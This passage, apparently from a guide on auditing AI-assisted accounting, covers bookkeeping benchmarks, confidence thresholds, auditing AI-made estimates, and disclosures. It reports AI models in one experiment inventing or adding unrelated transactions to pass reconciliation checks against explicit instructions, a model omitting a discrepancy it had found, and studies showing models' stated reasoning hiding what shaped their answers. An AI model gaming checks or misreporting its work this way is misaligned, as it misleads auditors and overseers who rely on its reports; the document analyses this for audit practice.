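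Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes results showing that, after the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Over time, all the models' overall balances moved further away, ending up more than 15% off, a difference of about half a million dollars. The models put some transactions in the wrong category. They also recorded some before interpreting the source data correctly, and then had trouble correcting them.

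The models consistently passed the test's reconciliation checks even while they were confused, according to Penrose's own description, quoted in comments on the discussion site frontpage. Some invented transactions or added unrelated ones until the numbers agreed, although Penrose had explicitly told them not to. The models, which the comments say included OpenAI's o3, could also write new tools in Python and use them right away.

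Unrelated transactions that add up to the right amount are easy to find. Suppose an agent has 30 unmatched payments averaging $500. It can combine them in more than a billion ways, but the totals can take only about 1.5 million values, counted in cents, so on average about 700 combinations produce each total. If the agent has to explain a difference of $6,200, many combinations will probably match it exactly, so an exact match is almost no evidence that the agent chose the right one.

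People also make up entries to force a reconciliation to balance, and accountants call such an entry a plug. An auditor can look for plugs by listing the entries that the agent posted after its first failed check and asking for the document that supports each one. She can do this only if the company keeps a record of the failed attempts as well as the final, balanced version.

A later experiment suggests that telling a model about a difference can have a similar side effect. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave models bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents from invented companies and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. Some bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, which the model was supposed to report instead of producing a balance sheet. In one variant, software compared each model's balance sheet with the one its own entries implied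 and told the model the differences. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the rate at which smaller models correctly identified contradictions fell by 13 to 52 points.

The feedback clearly helped with documents that could be reconciled, but it seems to have made some models more likely to force an answer from documents that couldn't. A company takes the same risk if it lets an agent retry until a check passes. It would be safer to let the agent stop and report an unexplained difference of $6,200, and not to judge it by how often it gets the difference to zero.

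### Newer tests of AI bookkeeping

Newer models have replaced the ones tested in AccountingBench, so its 15% is not an estimate of how today's models would do. The APEX-Accounting benchmark of July 2026 tested nine newer models on 160 tasks, including 61 reconciliations. More than 40 accounting experts designed the tasks around ten invented companies, each at a month-end close, and planted contradictions in the files. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria overall and 59.4% for reconciliations.

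Benchek and colleagues ran every model eight times on each task. The best model got 21.5% of tasks completely right at least once, and no model got more than 2.6% completely right all eight times. The second figure is more relevant to an auditor, since a company usually posts the first answer without knowing whether it is correct. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, a summary from the company behind the test, describes a model that finds a discrepancy early and then omits or contradicts it in the final entry. An auditor who read only the model's working notes could wrongly conclude that it had dealt with the discrepancy.

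Models have done much better on simpler versions of these tasks. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, published by Mercor in October, Barton (2026) gave four month-end close tasks to 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience. The accountants scored about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5, which the July test did not include, scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes on each.

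This is strong evidence that current models can outperform junior accountants on well-defined closing work, but it doesn't mean accountants normally get 63% of a close wrong. The task designers hid traps in the files, and one overlooked number could lose most of the points. They expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no experience with the company. Twenty perfect attempts at four tasks are too few to establish the very low error rate an auditor would want for 36,000 entries a year.

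In AccountingBench, each month starts from the books the model left the month before. This is the feature that matters most for the maintenance company, and neither test repeats it. A company could test this itself by giving the agent last year's records from January onward and comparing its December balances with the audited ones.

*Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tests a problem closer to that of misrecorded repairs. It gave 12 models the evidence for 118 cryptocurrency transactions from seven real organizations and asked for the complete journal entries. In each model's best of three attempts, the amounts matched the organization's own entry 97.8% of the time, but the models chose the right main account only 56.3% of the time. A reconciliation that compares amounts would miss most of these account errors.

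Cryptocurrency is an unusually hard case, and in half of the tasks the models had to choose from at least 569 accounts. The answer key was what the organization had actually recorded. Since companies have treated crypto assets differently, a model that chose another account may sometimes have had a defensible reason. But the gap between amounts and accounts is so large that such cases probably don't explain all of it.

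Software vendors have published results too, but they sell products that compete with general models. The accounting software vendor DualEntry tested 19 models in *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*, and none scored above 70%. In Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, the company partly attributes the results to the general models' limited access to tools and data, so the scores may be a poor guide to how agents with both perform. Another vendor, Digits, found that five general models classified 2,000 transactions more accurately than outsourced accountants. The best of the five was about 81% accurate, compared with 97.8% for Digits' own product.

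### Accountants who work with AI

Results look better when accountants use AI and keep checking the books. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and studied hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The firms used software that classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers with 12% more detail. They also moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Public Accountant reports that quality did not fall and often improved.

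The survey is weaker evidence than the number of respondents suggests. According to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), nine respondents worked for the researchers' partner firm and almost all the others used its software. People who dislike a product tend to stop using it, and busy accountants may have more reason to buy it.

The field data allow a better comparison. *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie's description of the project, explains that firms received the software at different times, so the researchers could compare firms that already had it with firms still waiting for it. This comparison removes effects common to all firms, such as a busy tax season, but it would still be biased if early adopters were already improving faster than late ones.

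The findings of this study and AccountingBench can both be right, because the models' mistakes in AccountingBench carried over into later months, while the accountants in this study could correct the software's mistakes before the next month. If the maintenance company's accountants find and correct 80% of the wrong entries at each close, the error for the year falls from $360,000 to $72,000. If they find none, the error stays at $360,000 and the company's only gain is closing its books a week earlier.

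The two studies also measured different things. AccountingBench compared balances with an accountant's, while the field study measured speed and detail. Those are signs of a better process, but they don't establish that the entries are right. If the maintenance company's agent filed its 720 repairs under a new account called "replacement units", the ledger would be more detailed but no more accurate.

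How much accountants correct the software's work seems to depend on their experience. The software showed a confidence score for each classification. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while less experienced ones sometimes accepted the answer anyway. CFO Dive adds that less experienced accountants also ignored some useful suggestions and so gained less from the software. An auditor at a firm that uses such software would want to know who reviews the uncertain entries and whether the scores are reliable enough to guide that review.

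### COSO's auto-posting example, step by step

Confidence scores matter even more when software uses them to decide which entries a person sees. The reconciliation agent in COSO's example posts only high-confidence entries that break no policy and queues the rest for human review.

The maintenance company could set the threshold at 95% and add a policy against recording anything that costs less than $2,500 as equipment. This fixed rule would send the 60 misrecorded repairs to the queue every month, however confident the model was about them. COSO also wants the queue to give reviewers enough context. A reviewer who sees only "Equipment, $500, 91%" will probably approve the entry, but the plumber's invoice would show that it was a repair.

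The company won't have a fixed rule for every kind of mistake, so it also depends on the threshold. A threshold works only if the wrong entries tend to have low scores. Suppose two tools each process 9,000 entries a quarter and each gets 180 wrong, or 2%:

| Stated confidence | Entries | Wrong with tool A | Wrong with tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% or more | 6,000 | 12 | 90 |
| 95% to 98% | 2,100 | 33 | 63 |
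| 90% to 95% | 600 | 45 | 18 |
| Below 90% | 300 | 90 | 9 |

The two tools have the same overall accuracy, and with a threshold of 95%, both post 8,100 entries and send 900 to the queue for review. Tool A's queue contains 135 of the 180 wrong entries. If reviewers correct them all, 45 wrong entries remain, which at $500 each comes to $90,000 a year. Tool B's queue contains only 27 wrong entries. The other 153 go straight into the ledger and come to $306,000 a year, which is above performance materiality.

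A vendor's statement that its tool is 98% accurate therefore can't justify a threshold, and neither can the scores themselves. In some tools, the score is just a number the model writes when asked how sure it is, so it needs checking like any other output. The company needs to have people pick random entries from each band of scores, compare them with the invoices, and count the errors. If the top band had tool B's error rate of 1.5%, a sample of 199 entries would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. The scores don't have to be exactly right, as long as the company has measured the error rate above the threshold and found it to be low.

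The auditor should ask for this test and repeat part of it. She should also check when the test was run, because a new version of the model can score the same entries differently. If the new version gives every entry a higher confidence score, some entries that used to go to a person will pass a 95% threshold, even though nobody has changed a setting.

COSO's appendix lists "threshold creep" as a risk of automated posting. At the end of a busy month, staff may be tempted to lower the threshold from 95% to 90% to shorten the queue. With tool A, this cuts the queue from 900 entries a quarter to 300, but it also lets another 45 wrong entries through, raising the yearly error from $90,000 to $180,000. COSO wants several people to approve such a change and the evidence for it to be logged.

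COSO also calls for sampling after the change to confirm that the tool is still accurate. This sample should come from the entries the change affected, here the 600 with scores between 90% and 95%. If the company instead samples 60 of all 8,700 entries that the tool now posts automatically, only about four will come from that group, which is too few to show whether the new threshold is safe.

The measures COSO suggests for automated posting include the rate at which staff reverse entries, but the 720 repairs recorded in the equipment account would not raise that rate until someone found the first one. The company's regular samples therefore have to include automatic entries that nobody has questioned, and whoever checks them has to open the invoices.

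## How auditors test estimates made with AI

A plumber's invoice can show whether an agent recorded a $500 repair correctly, but some amounts in the accounts depend on future events, so no such document exists yet. When the pump manufacturer closes its books on December 31, it has to record the expected cost of repairing that year's pumps under their two-year warranty, even though most of the pumps that will break down are still running.

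### Why an estimate has a range

Many companies have to estimate amounts of this kind. A bank estimates its credit losses, the loans that customers will never repay. A manufacturer records a warranty provision, a liability for the repairs it expects to make. A patent owner may have to value a patent that nobody has offered to buy.

The AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*, which reprints the international standard ISA 540, defines estimation uncertainty as susceptibility to "an inherent lack of precision in measurement". Suppose the pump manufacturer owns a patent that will earn $2 million a year in royalties for ten more years. Money due later is worth less today, so the accountants discount the royalties at an assumed interest rate. At 8% the patent is worth $13.4 million, and at 10% it is worth $12.3 million. Competent people could defend either rate, yet the two values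 differ by $1.1 million, which is more than the company's materiality of $1 million.

An auditor therefore asks whether an estimate was reasonable given what the company knew, or should have known, when it signed the accounts. If a heat wave the following summer breaks thousands of pumps, the warranty estimate will turn out too low, but it won't have been an error. But if the company overlooked repair records it already had, the estimate was wrong from the start. ISA 540 requires auditors to review how earlier estimates turned out, though the review isn't meant to second-guess judgments that were appropriate at the time.

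Using AI doesn't remove this uncertainty. If the manufacturer runs its model ten times and gets forecasts between 2.0% and 2.2% of sales, that range shows how much the model's answers vary, not how far they are from the eventual claims. All ten forecasts could be too low for the same reason.

### Three ways to test an estimate

The PCAOB's *AS 2501* and ISA 540 offer the auditor the same three approaches, which she can use alone or together:

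| Approach | What she would do with the warranty forecast | Does she need insight into the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the company's process | Examine the method, data and assumptions behind the forecast | Yes for the method and assumptions, mostly not for the data |
| Develop an independent estimate | Forecast the claims herself from repair records | No |
| Use events after year-end | Count the claims that arrive in January and February | No |

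Even when an auditor makes her own estimate, AS 2501 requires her to take account of the company's process and main assumptions, so that she considers the factors that matter. If the manufacturer switched to a cheaper motor in July, she needs to know about the change whether or not the AI model used that information, but not how it affected the model's output.

The best approach depends on the estimate. If the company settles a lawsuit in February, the auditor has little doubt about what it owed in December. Warranty claims arrive over two years, but a manufacturer's long repair history gives the auditor plenty of data for her own forecast. A patent on an unproven technology may have neither a history nor an early outcome, so she depends more on the company's process.

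### Why the model forecast 2.1%

Suppose the manufacturer gives its repair records to an AI system, which forecasts that claims on this year's pumps will cost 2.1% of sales. Sales were $200 million, so the company records $4.2 million. The auditor starts with the process and asks for the records:

| Pumps sold | Cost of claims so far, as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| Four years ago | 2.4% |
| Three years ago | 2.7% |
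| Two years ago | 3.0% |
| Last year | 1.8% |
| This year | 0.6% |

The average of the five rates is exactly 2.1%. But the warranty has run out only on the pumps in the first three rows, so the last two rates will rise as customers make more claims. The model seems to have treated all five years as complete, which the auditor can find with a calculator.

She also has to test the data itself. The accounting firm RSM points out that AI can affect reported results through data and assumptions without posting an entry. For example, the manufacturer's service desk might use a different AI tool to sort customers' calls into warranty claims and damage caused by misuse. If that tool wrongly labels one warranty claim in ten as misuse, a true claim rate of 3.0% appears in the records as 2.7%, and the forecast is $600,000 too low. To find such errors, she can read the technicians' reports for a sample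 of calls labeled as misuse.

AS 2501 also requires the auditor to check whether the company uses the data consistently. If the manufacturer expects 2.8% of pumps to fail when it values its stock of spare parts, but assumes a lower failure rate for the same pumps in its warranty forecast, it needs to explain at least one of the two rates.

An auditor has to find out why a company changed its method. If the company knows that its old spreadsheet gives 2.7% and its new AI system gives 2.1%, she has to understand why it preferred the lower figure. If the AI wrote a program that does the forecasting, she can read and test the program. If the model produced the number directly, she can change the inputs and see how the forecast changes. For example, if she raises every past claim by 10%, a sensible forecast should rise by about 10%. She should repeat the test several times because the model's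 answers vary. These tests show how the model responds to a few changes, but not what method it uses.

**The important assumptions** are those that can change the estimate a lot, that someone could easily manipulate, that nobody can observe, or that depend on the company's own plans. For the pumps, they might include the reliability of the new motor and a plan to repair broken pumps instead of replacing them. A model may leave these assumptions unstated, so someone at the company has to write them down and justify each one without relying on the fact that the AI chose it.

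Under ISA 540, the auditor also examines whether management understood and dealt with the uncertainty. A finance chief who accepted 2.1% without considering any other figure probably did neither. In that case, according to the IAASB's *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches*, the auditor asks management to reconsider its figure or disclose more about the uncertainty, evaluates whether the company has a control deficiency, and, as far as practicable, develops her own estimate or range.

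### From the auditor's range to a $0.6 million misstatement

The auditor finds rates of 2.4% to 3.0% for the finished years and can also project rates for the unfinished ones. If the company sells pumps evenly through the year and claims arrive evenly over the two-year warranty, last year's pumps have produced three-quarters of their claims and this year's a quarter. The projected rate is therefore 2.4% for both years (1.8% ÷ 0.75 and 0.6% ÷ 0.25). After checking that this year's pumps are similar to the earlier ones, she settles on a range of 2.4% to 3.0%, or $4.8 million to $6.0 million.

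The company's $4.2 million lies below the range. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, if the evidence supports a range and the recorded estimate falls outside it, the misstatement is the difference from the closest reasonable estimate:

$4.8 million − $4.2 million = $0.6 million

ISA 540 leads to the same result. Repairs the company has already paid for reduce its figure and the auditor's by the same amount, so they don't change the difference between the two.

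The size of the misstatement depends heavily on whether the auditor's evidence supports a range or a single figure. If it supported only 2.7%, or $5.4 million, the misstatement would be $1.2 million, which is above materiality. With the range, the misstatement is $0.6 million, which is below both materiality and the $750,000 testing threshold but still counts toward the total. If the company has also set aside $500,000 too little for unpaid invoices, the two errors together overstate profit by $1.1 million, and the statements are materially wrong unless the company corrects at least one of them.

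The company could remove the misstatement by raising its estimate to $4.8 million, the lowest figure in the range. An estimate inside the range is ordinarily not misstated, even if the evidence better supports another amount. AS 2501 would still require the auditor to consider bias, both in each estimate and in all of them together. Suppose the estimates for warranties, unpaid invoices and unsold pumps are each within their range, but each adds $400,000 more to profit than the midpoint would. None is a misstatement, but together they make profit $1.2 million higher than the midpoints would.

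AI could make this kind of bias harder to see. A manager who wants a low figure can run the model several times with slightly different instructions and keep the lowest answer. The auditor would need a record of every run to notice.

### When the range is wider than materiality

The auditor's range for the pumps is $4.8 million to $6.0 million. Either amount would be acceptable for the company to record, although the $1.2 million difference in profit is more than the $1 million materiality threshold.

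The width of the auditor's range can determine whether she finds a misstatement, though not how she measures one. If she had less data and could support only a range of 2.0% to 3.5%, or $4 million to $7 million, the company's $4.2 million would fall inside it and she would report no misstatement. AS 2501 limits how far a company can benefit from an auditor's lack of knowledge by requiring that the range include only reasonable outcomes and rest on sufficient evidence. Before accepting a wide range, she should try to narrow it, for instance by forecasting pumps with the old and new motors separately.

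Some ranges for estimates stay wide however much work the auditor does. Grant Thornton's *ISA 540 (Revised) Post-Implementation Survey* (2026), the audit firm network's reply to an IAASB questionnaire, supports ISA 540 in letting auditors use a wide range in certain cases. The questionnaire mentions ranges that are multiples of materiality. When the range is that wide, readers of the accounts rely more on the notes, which should tell them how uncertain the figure is and which assumptions it depends on.

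Grant Thornton adds that auditors still struggle to evaluate misstatements in estimates, including ones without much uncertainty. It is also concerned about a conflict with the IAASB's proposal to cap unexplained differences in analytical procedures at performance materiality. The company's estimate of $4.2 million is acceptable because it falls within the range of $4 million to $7 million. But if the auditor uses the midpoint, $5.5 million, as her expectation in an analytical procedure, the difference is $1.3 million. That exceeds the $750,000 cap, so she has to investigate. The conflict is limited because having to investigate a difference doesn't make it a misstatement, but two auditors with the same data could still do quite different amounts of work depending on whether they call the test an analytical procedure.

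### What claims after year-end can show

If the auditor signs her report at the end of February, she can count two months of new claims. If an average claim costs $5,000 and claims arrive evenly over the warranty period, this year's pumps should produce about 70 claims in those two months at the company's rate of 2.1%, 80 at 2.4% and 100 at 3.0%.

If 100 claims arrive, the company's forecast is very hard to defend, because a true rate of 2.1% would produce that many by chance less than once in a thousand times. If 80 arrive, she has learned little, because the same rate would produce 80 or more about 13% of the time. These figures assume that pumps fail independently, so they would be less reliable if one batch were faulty.

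The auditor also has to consider whether events after year-end reflect conditions at year-end. Claims from a cold snap in February would be poor evidence of what the company should have expected in December. AS 2501 notes that conditions are more likely to have changed as more time passes.

Auditors can also compare earlier forecasts with actual results. If an unbiased method is equally likely to come out too high or too low, it will be too low five years in a row only about 3% of the time. But an annual estimate takes five years to produce that many results, and the record starts again when a company adopts a new model. A bank with 50,000 loans has far more outcomes to compare, although a single recession can affect most of them at once.

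The company can try to create a track record by giving the new model old data and asking it to forecast a year that has already ended. This works well for private repair records that the model was not trained on. It works badly for credit losses, because a language model's training data may include what happened to unemployment that year. If so, the test would overstate how well the model forecasts. A better test is to make a forecast now, save it so that no one can change it, and compare it with what happens.

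### Whether an auditor can accept an estimate that nobody can explain

Some company representatives doubted in 2024 that anyone could audit black-box tools. For estimates, the argument could go like this:

1. An auditor can accept an estimate only with sufficient evidence that it is reasonable.
2. An estimate is reasonable only if the company chose a suitable method, data and assumptions.
3. An auditor can judge the method and assumptions only if somebody can state them.
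4. Nobody can state how the AI arrived at its estimate.
5. Therefore the auditor can't accept the estimate.

The opening premise restates what the standards require. ISA 540 also supports the premise about method, data and assumptions, because it defines a reasonable estimate partly by how the company made it. The claim that nobody can state how the AI reached its figure is true of some systems but false where the AI wrote a readable program. Even with a black box, the auditor can usually inspect the instructions and data.

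Critics of the argument can reject the third premise. An auditor can often judge an estimate without testing the company's process, because AS 2501 allows her to compare it with an independent estimate or later events. If the manufacturer's AI had forecast 2.6%, or $5.2 million, the figure would be within her range, which would be good evidence that it was reasonable. People's estimates are sometimes opaque too. An experienced controller may not be able to explain fully why 2.6% feels right, and auditors already compare such judgments with their own estimates and later results.

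This reply is convincing for the pumps, but less so for the patent on an unproven technology. If the evidence supports any value from $5 million to $25 million, an independent range rules out very little, and the royalties that would test the estimate will take ten years to arrive. The auditor then has to rely mostly on the company's reasons for its figure. If nobody can give those reasons, the original argument is close to right.

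An auditor's independent forecast tests only the amount of the estimate, but accounting rules often require a company to disclose its main assumptions too, which it can't do if nobody knows them. The forecast also provides no evidence about the company's own controls, which an ICFR opinion covers.

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by making the estimate with a method it can state and using the AI only to check the result. The pump manufacturer could project its claims from the finished years, compare the result with the AI's figure and investigate the difference. It would lose whatever extra accuracy the AI offers, unless it found a factor that its own method had missed.

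### Whether a model's explanation counts as evidence

A company might instead ask the model to explain its estimate. Research from 2025 gives auditors reason to be cautious about such explanations, even though current models can produce fluent, detailed reasons for almost any figure.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have known that the hint had changed the answer.

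Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, and correctly answered 95. When asked how it had reached that answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, instead of the one it had used.

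A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model has to write out the steps to reach an answer. The AI evaluation organization METR repeated the hint test with hints so complicated that the model had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the hint. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Even so, a ten-step calculation that leads to a warranty forecast deserves more of an auditor's attention than a paragraph the model writes afterward to defend it.

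Suppose the manufacturer asks a model how fast its patent royalties will grow, and the request mentions that the board expects 6%. The model returns 6%, with strong demand for pumps as the explanation. If royalties start at $2 million and the discount rate is 10%, the patent is worth $15.5 million at that growth rate. The auditor can have the company repeat the request ten times without the board's figure. If the answers average 3%, the value falls to $13.8 million. The board's expectation, which did not appear in the model's explanation, probably added $1.7 million to the estimate.

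Auditors do best to treat a model's explanation as a list of claims to check. If the model attributes a low warranty forecast for pumps to better motors, the auditor can compare how often old and new pumps broke down in their first six months. If the new ones failed less often, her evidence is the repair records, and the explanation only helped her decide what to check.

If the AI instead supplies a spreadsheet that calculates $5.4 million from the repair records, and the company adopts that calculation as its method, the auditor can test it like any other formula.

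### Experiments on how people weigh AI estimates

Independent estimates help only if auditors act on them. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether auditors do so by giving them evidence that contradicted management's complex estimate. Some auditors learned that the evidence came from their own firm's AI system, and others that it came from a human specialist. Those who were told it came from AI proposed smaller adjustments. *Man Versus Machine*, the resulting paper, attributes this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a computer's advice more than the same advice from a person.

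The effect was stronger when management had used relatively objective inputs. The warranty case rests largely on counts of repairs, so an auditor whose firm's AI forecasts 2.7% may be too willing to defer to a client who has recorded 2.1%.

Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, tested whether the type of algorithm affects auditors' reliance on its estimates. The 100 auditors in the study, who averaged about seven and a half years in public accounting, reviewed an oil and gas company's estimate of a patent's value. The company had written the patent down by $13.2 million. The estimate from the audit firm's system implied a write-down $10.5 million larger, mainly because the system forecast slower revenue growth.

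The researchers told half of the auditors that the system used learning algorithms, which adapt over time, and the other half that it used static ones, which stay fixed. They also varied how uncertain future natural gas prices looked. The average adjustments the auditors proposed were:

| | Learning algorithm | Static algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| More uncertain prices | $6.59 million | $4.97 million |
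| Less uncertain prices | $5.74 million | $6.73 million |

Auditors gave more weight to the learning algorithm when prices were more uncertain, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. The researchers reported a 6% probability of seeing such a difference by chance, using one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction. The probability is about 12% with the more common two-sided test. On average, every group proposed less than two-thirds of the $10.5 million.

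A second experiment supports the result. Acting as managers at a company, 145 people with business degrees estimated a patent's value. They then saw a figure from the company's system, always 20% lower than their own, and could revise their estimate. Someone who moved from $10 million to $9 million after seeing $8 million had moved halfway to the system's figure. Participants again moved further toward the learning algorithm's figure when uncertainty was high. The Accounting Review later published the study. In a university summary, Gies College of Business' *Study* (2025), Ulla says that how a firm describes its system can significantly influence how much people rely on it.

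This should concern audit firms a little, because participants in the experiments were only told that the algorithm learned and had no evidence that it was more accurate. In practice, a system that keeps changing is also harder to test.

*Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) describes a study in which Cassandra Estep, Emily Griffith and Nikki MacKenzie asked 115 financial executives to value a patent for a fictional company after seeing an auditor's estimate. The executives, in four groups, learned whether their own company used AI or human specialists and whether the auditor's figure came from AI or a person.

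At companies that used AI, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when it came from AI than when it came from a person, a difference of $1,045,391 in the patent's value. At companies without AI, executives found the two sources about equally reasonable. According to an article from Emory University's Goizueta Business School, the auditor had proposed lowering the value, and executives at the AI-using companies accepted more of the reduction when it came from AI because they thought AI's figure was more accurate. The participants had no bonus or share price at stake, and real executives might resist more.

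None of these experiments asked auditors to judge an estimate that a client had made with AI, and studies that do so seem to be rare. The existing results could support two different predictions. An auditor who distrusts algorithms might examine a client's AI forecast more closely, but she might also start from the client's figure and adjust it too little, whatever its source. PCAOB staff warn in *Audit Focus* that auditors may anchor on management's estimates and give too little weight to contradicting evidence. Researchers could test this by showing auditors the same 2.1% forecast, telling half that it came from AI and half that it came from the controller, and comparing the adjustments they propose.

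Until someone does, an auditor can protect herself with fairly little effort by working out her own range before she looks at the company's figure. She can learn about the new motors and the repair records without seeing the 2.1%.

### What finance leaders and audit firms said in 2026

O'Bannon (2026) reported in November, in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*, that AI had come to be used in the estimates and judgments that external auditors review. In *Beyond adoption* (2026), a survey of 200 finance leaders by the audit firm BDO, 99% said their organization used AI to generate or inform at least one estimate or judgment that its auditor reviewed.

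That figure probably makes the change look larger than it is, because "inform" could cover a single case in which a controller asked a chatbot about interest rates before choosing one herself. Among the same leaders, 95% felt very or somewhat prepared to explain AI-generated estimates and similar information to their auditor and support them with evidence, but only 49% said they had the documentation and processes to substantiate all their AI-assisted outputs. At least 46% therefore felt prepared but did not say they had that documentation and those processes. Also, 86% worried that too much reliance on AI could reduce human judgment.

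Auditors may not be fully ready either. In August, AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, reported that the readiness gap lies in auditing the AI that clients use, rather than in the AI that auditors use. KPMG's US head of audit, Christian Peo, expects future auditors to give assurance over both financial statements and the AI systems that help produce them. Assurance over the systems would help most with estimates like the unproven patent, where the auditor has little else to compare the figure with.

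Some regulators and auditors disagree about when an estimate requires a specialist. According to Grant Thornton, regulators in certain countries expect an expert on every audit of estimates, even when the team has the skills and ISA 540 doesn't require one. An accountant who understands how to treat years with claims still coming in could test the pump warranty estimate without a data scientist. Leaving out the data scientist would be harder to justify if a bank's model scored millions of loans.

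Regulators in some countries have also questioned auditors who chose not to test the controls over an estimate. ISA 540 usually leaves that choice to the auditor, and Grant Thornton's member firms report that auditors now focus less on testing controls because the standard already prescribes other procedures. But the controls over an AI estimate are worth testing even when the auditor has a good range of her own. The manufacturer can quickly correct this year's $4.2 million, but unless someone at the company checks for unfinished years, the model may make the same mistake next December.

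## How auditors check disclosures and accounting memos drafted with AI

After the pump manufacturer sets its warranty provision, it has to explain the figure. A note to the accounts describes the warranty and the main assumptions. The chief executive's letter in the annual report may mention that the new motors break down less often, and an internal memo records why the accountants chose their method. A company can draft all of this text with AI, but the auditor doesn't have to check every part equally closely.

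| Text | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|
| Notes to the financial statements | Audit them, because the opinion covers them |
| Management's commentary elsewhere in the annual report | Read it and look for material inconsistencies, without giving any assurance about it |
| Internal memo arguing for an accounting treatment | Weigh it as evidence of how management reached a judgment |

Where a paragraph appears in the annual report doesn't always determine which duty the auditor has. International accounting rules let a company put some required information about its financial risks in management's commentary, with a cross-reference from the notes. That information still counts as part of the financial statements, so the auditor has to find it and audit it.

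### Checking a note against the records and the rules

Suppose an AI tool drafts a note from the ledger, last year's note and a folder of contracts. The auditor checks each figure against the ledger and traces each factual statement to a contract or board minutes. She also compares the note with last year's and with what she has learned during the audit, because a tool that uses last year's note as a template can easily repeat "there are no lawsuits against the company" after a customer has sued.

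To find a subject that the note leaves out, the auditor has to start from the accounting rules, just as she started from the contracts to find the missing leases. The rules list what a company must disclose about subjects such as loans, leases and warranties. Audit firms turn these lists into checklists, and she looks in the notes for the answer to each question that applies. In the US, the PCAOB's AS 2810 requires her to evaluate whether the financial statements contain the information essential for a fair presentation. This evaluation covers the terminology and the amount of detail, so a note can fail because it is too vague.

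A sentence missing from a disclosure often has no dollar amount that auditors can compare with materiality. In an older alert, the Center for Audit Quality tells auditors that qualitative considerations are especially important when they evaluate misstatements in narrative disclosures.

Software can do part of the checklist work. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models judged whether extracts from financial reports fully met particular requirements. The best result under the international rules was about 78 on a scale where 100 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The models included Llama 2, from 2023, so current ones would probably do much better. But the scores varied widely with the wording of the question, which is a good reason to test any such tool on notes with known omissions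 before trusting it.

Fluent writing makes omissions harder to notice. A false figure usually conflicts with another record, which software can detect, but an omission leaves no conflict on the page. People's drafts often show where the writer was unsure, through a blank space, a question in the margin or a clumsy sentence. A language model can write an equally smooth paragraph about a loan whether or not it has the loan agreement.

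### A loan note with every figure right

Suppose the pump manufacturer has a $40 million bank loan, and its AI tool drafts a short note about it. The auditor checks every statement:

| Statement in the note | What she compares it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company owes $40 million | The bank's direct reply | Agrees |
| The interest rate is 6% | The first page of the loan agreement | Agrees |
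| Interest for the year was $2.4 million | Her own calculation | Agrees |
| The loan is due in June 2030 | The first page of the loan agreement | Agrees |
| The factory is security for the loan | The public property register | Agrees |

An auditor who stops here will accept the note. Comparing it with last year's note won't help, because the company had no trouble with the loan last year and both notes cover the same subjects.

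The rest of the loan agreement contains a covenant, a condition that the borrower has promised to meet. On December 31 each year, the company's current assets (mainly cash, unpaid invoices and unsold pumps) must be at least 1.5 times its current liabilities, the debts due within a year. If they aren't, the bank can demand the whole $40 million immediately. The auditor can test this condition with two figures from the balance sheet:

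$70 million ÷ $50 million = 1.4

The note doesn't mention that the company has broken the covenant. The balance sheet is probably wrong too. Under international accounting rules, the company has to move the $40 million into current liabilities unless the bank agreed by December 31 to wait at least 12 months. Under US rules, a waiver signed after year-end can also count if the bank signs it before the company issues its accounts and it lasts for more than a year from the balance sheet date.

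Without a waiver, current liabilities rise to $90 million and the ratio falls to 0.78. Profit doesn't change, but readers learn that a company with $4 million in the bank may have to repay $40 million at once. The auditor must then also consider whether the company can stay in business.

A disclosure checklist would reveal a breach of a loan agreement only if somebody had read the agreement. An accountant who has seen only the ledger may honestly tick "no" beside the question about whether the company has broken the terms of any loan. The auditor might find a warning in the board minutes, if the directors discussed the bank, or get one from the bank, if she asks about defaults when she confirms the balance.

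A current model would probably find the breach if given the whole agreement and the balance sheet and asked about covenants. The omission in this example comes from what the company gave the tool. The auditor should therefore ask which documents the tool received for each note, and read any important documents it did not receive.

### What management writes elsewhere in the annual report

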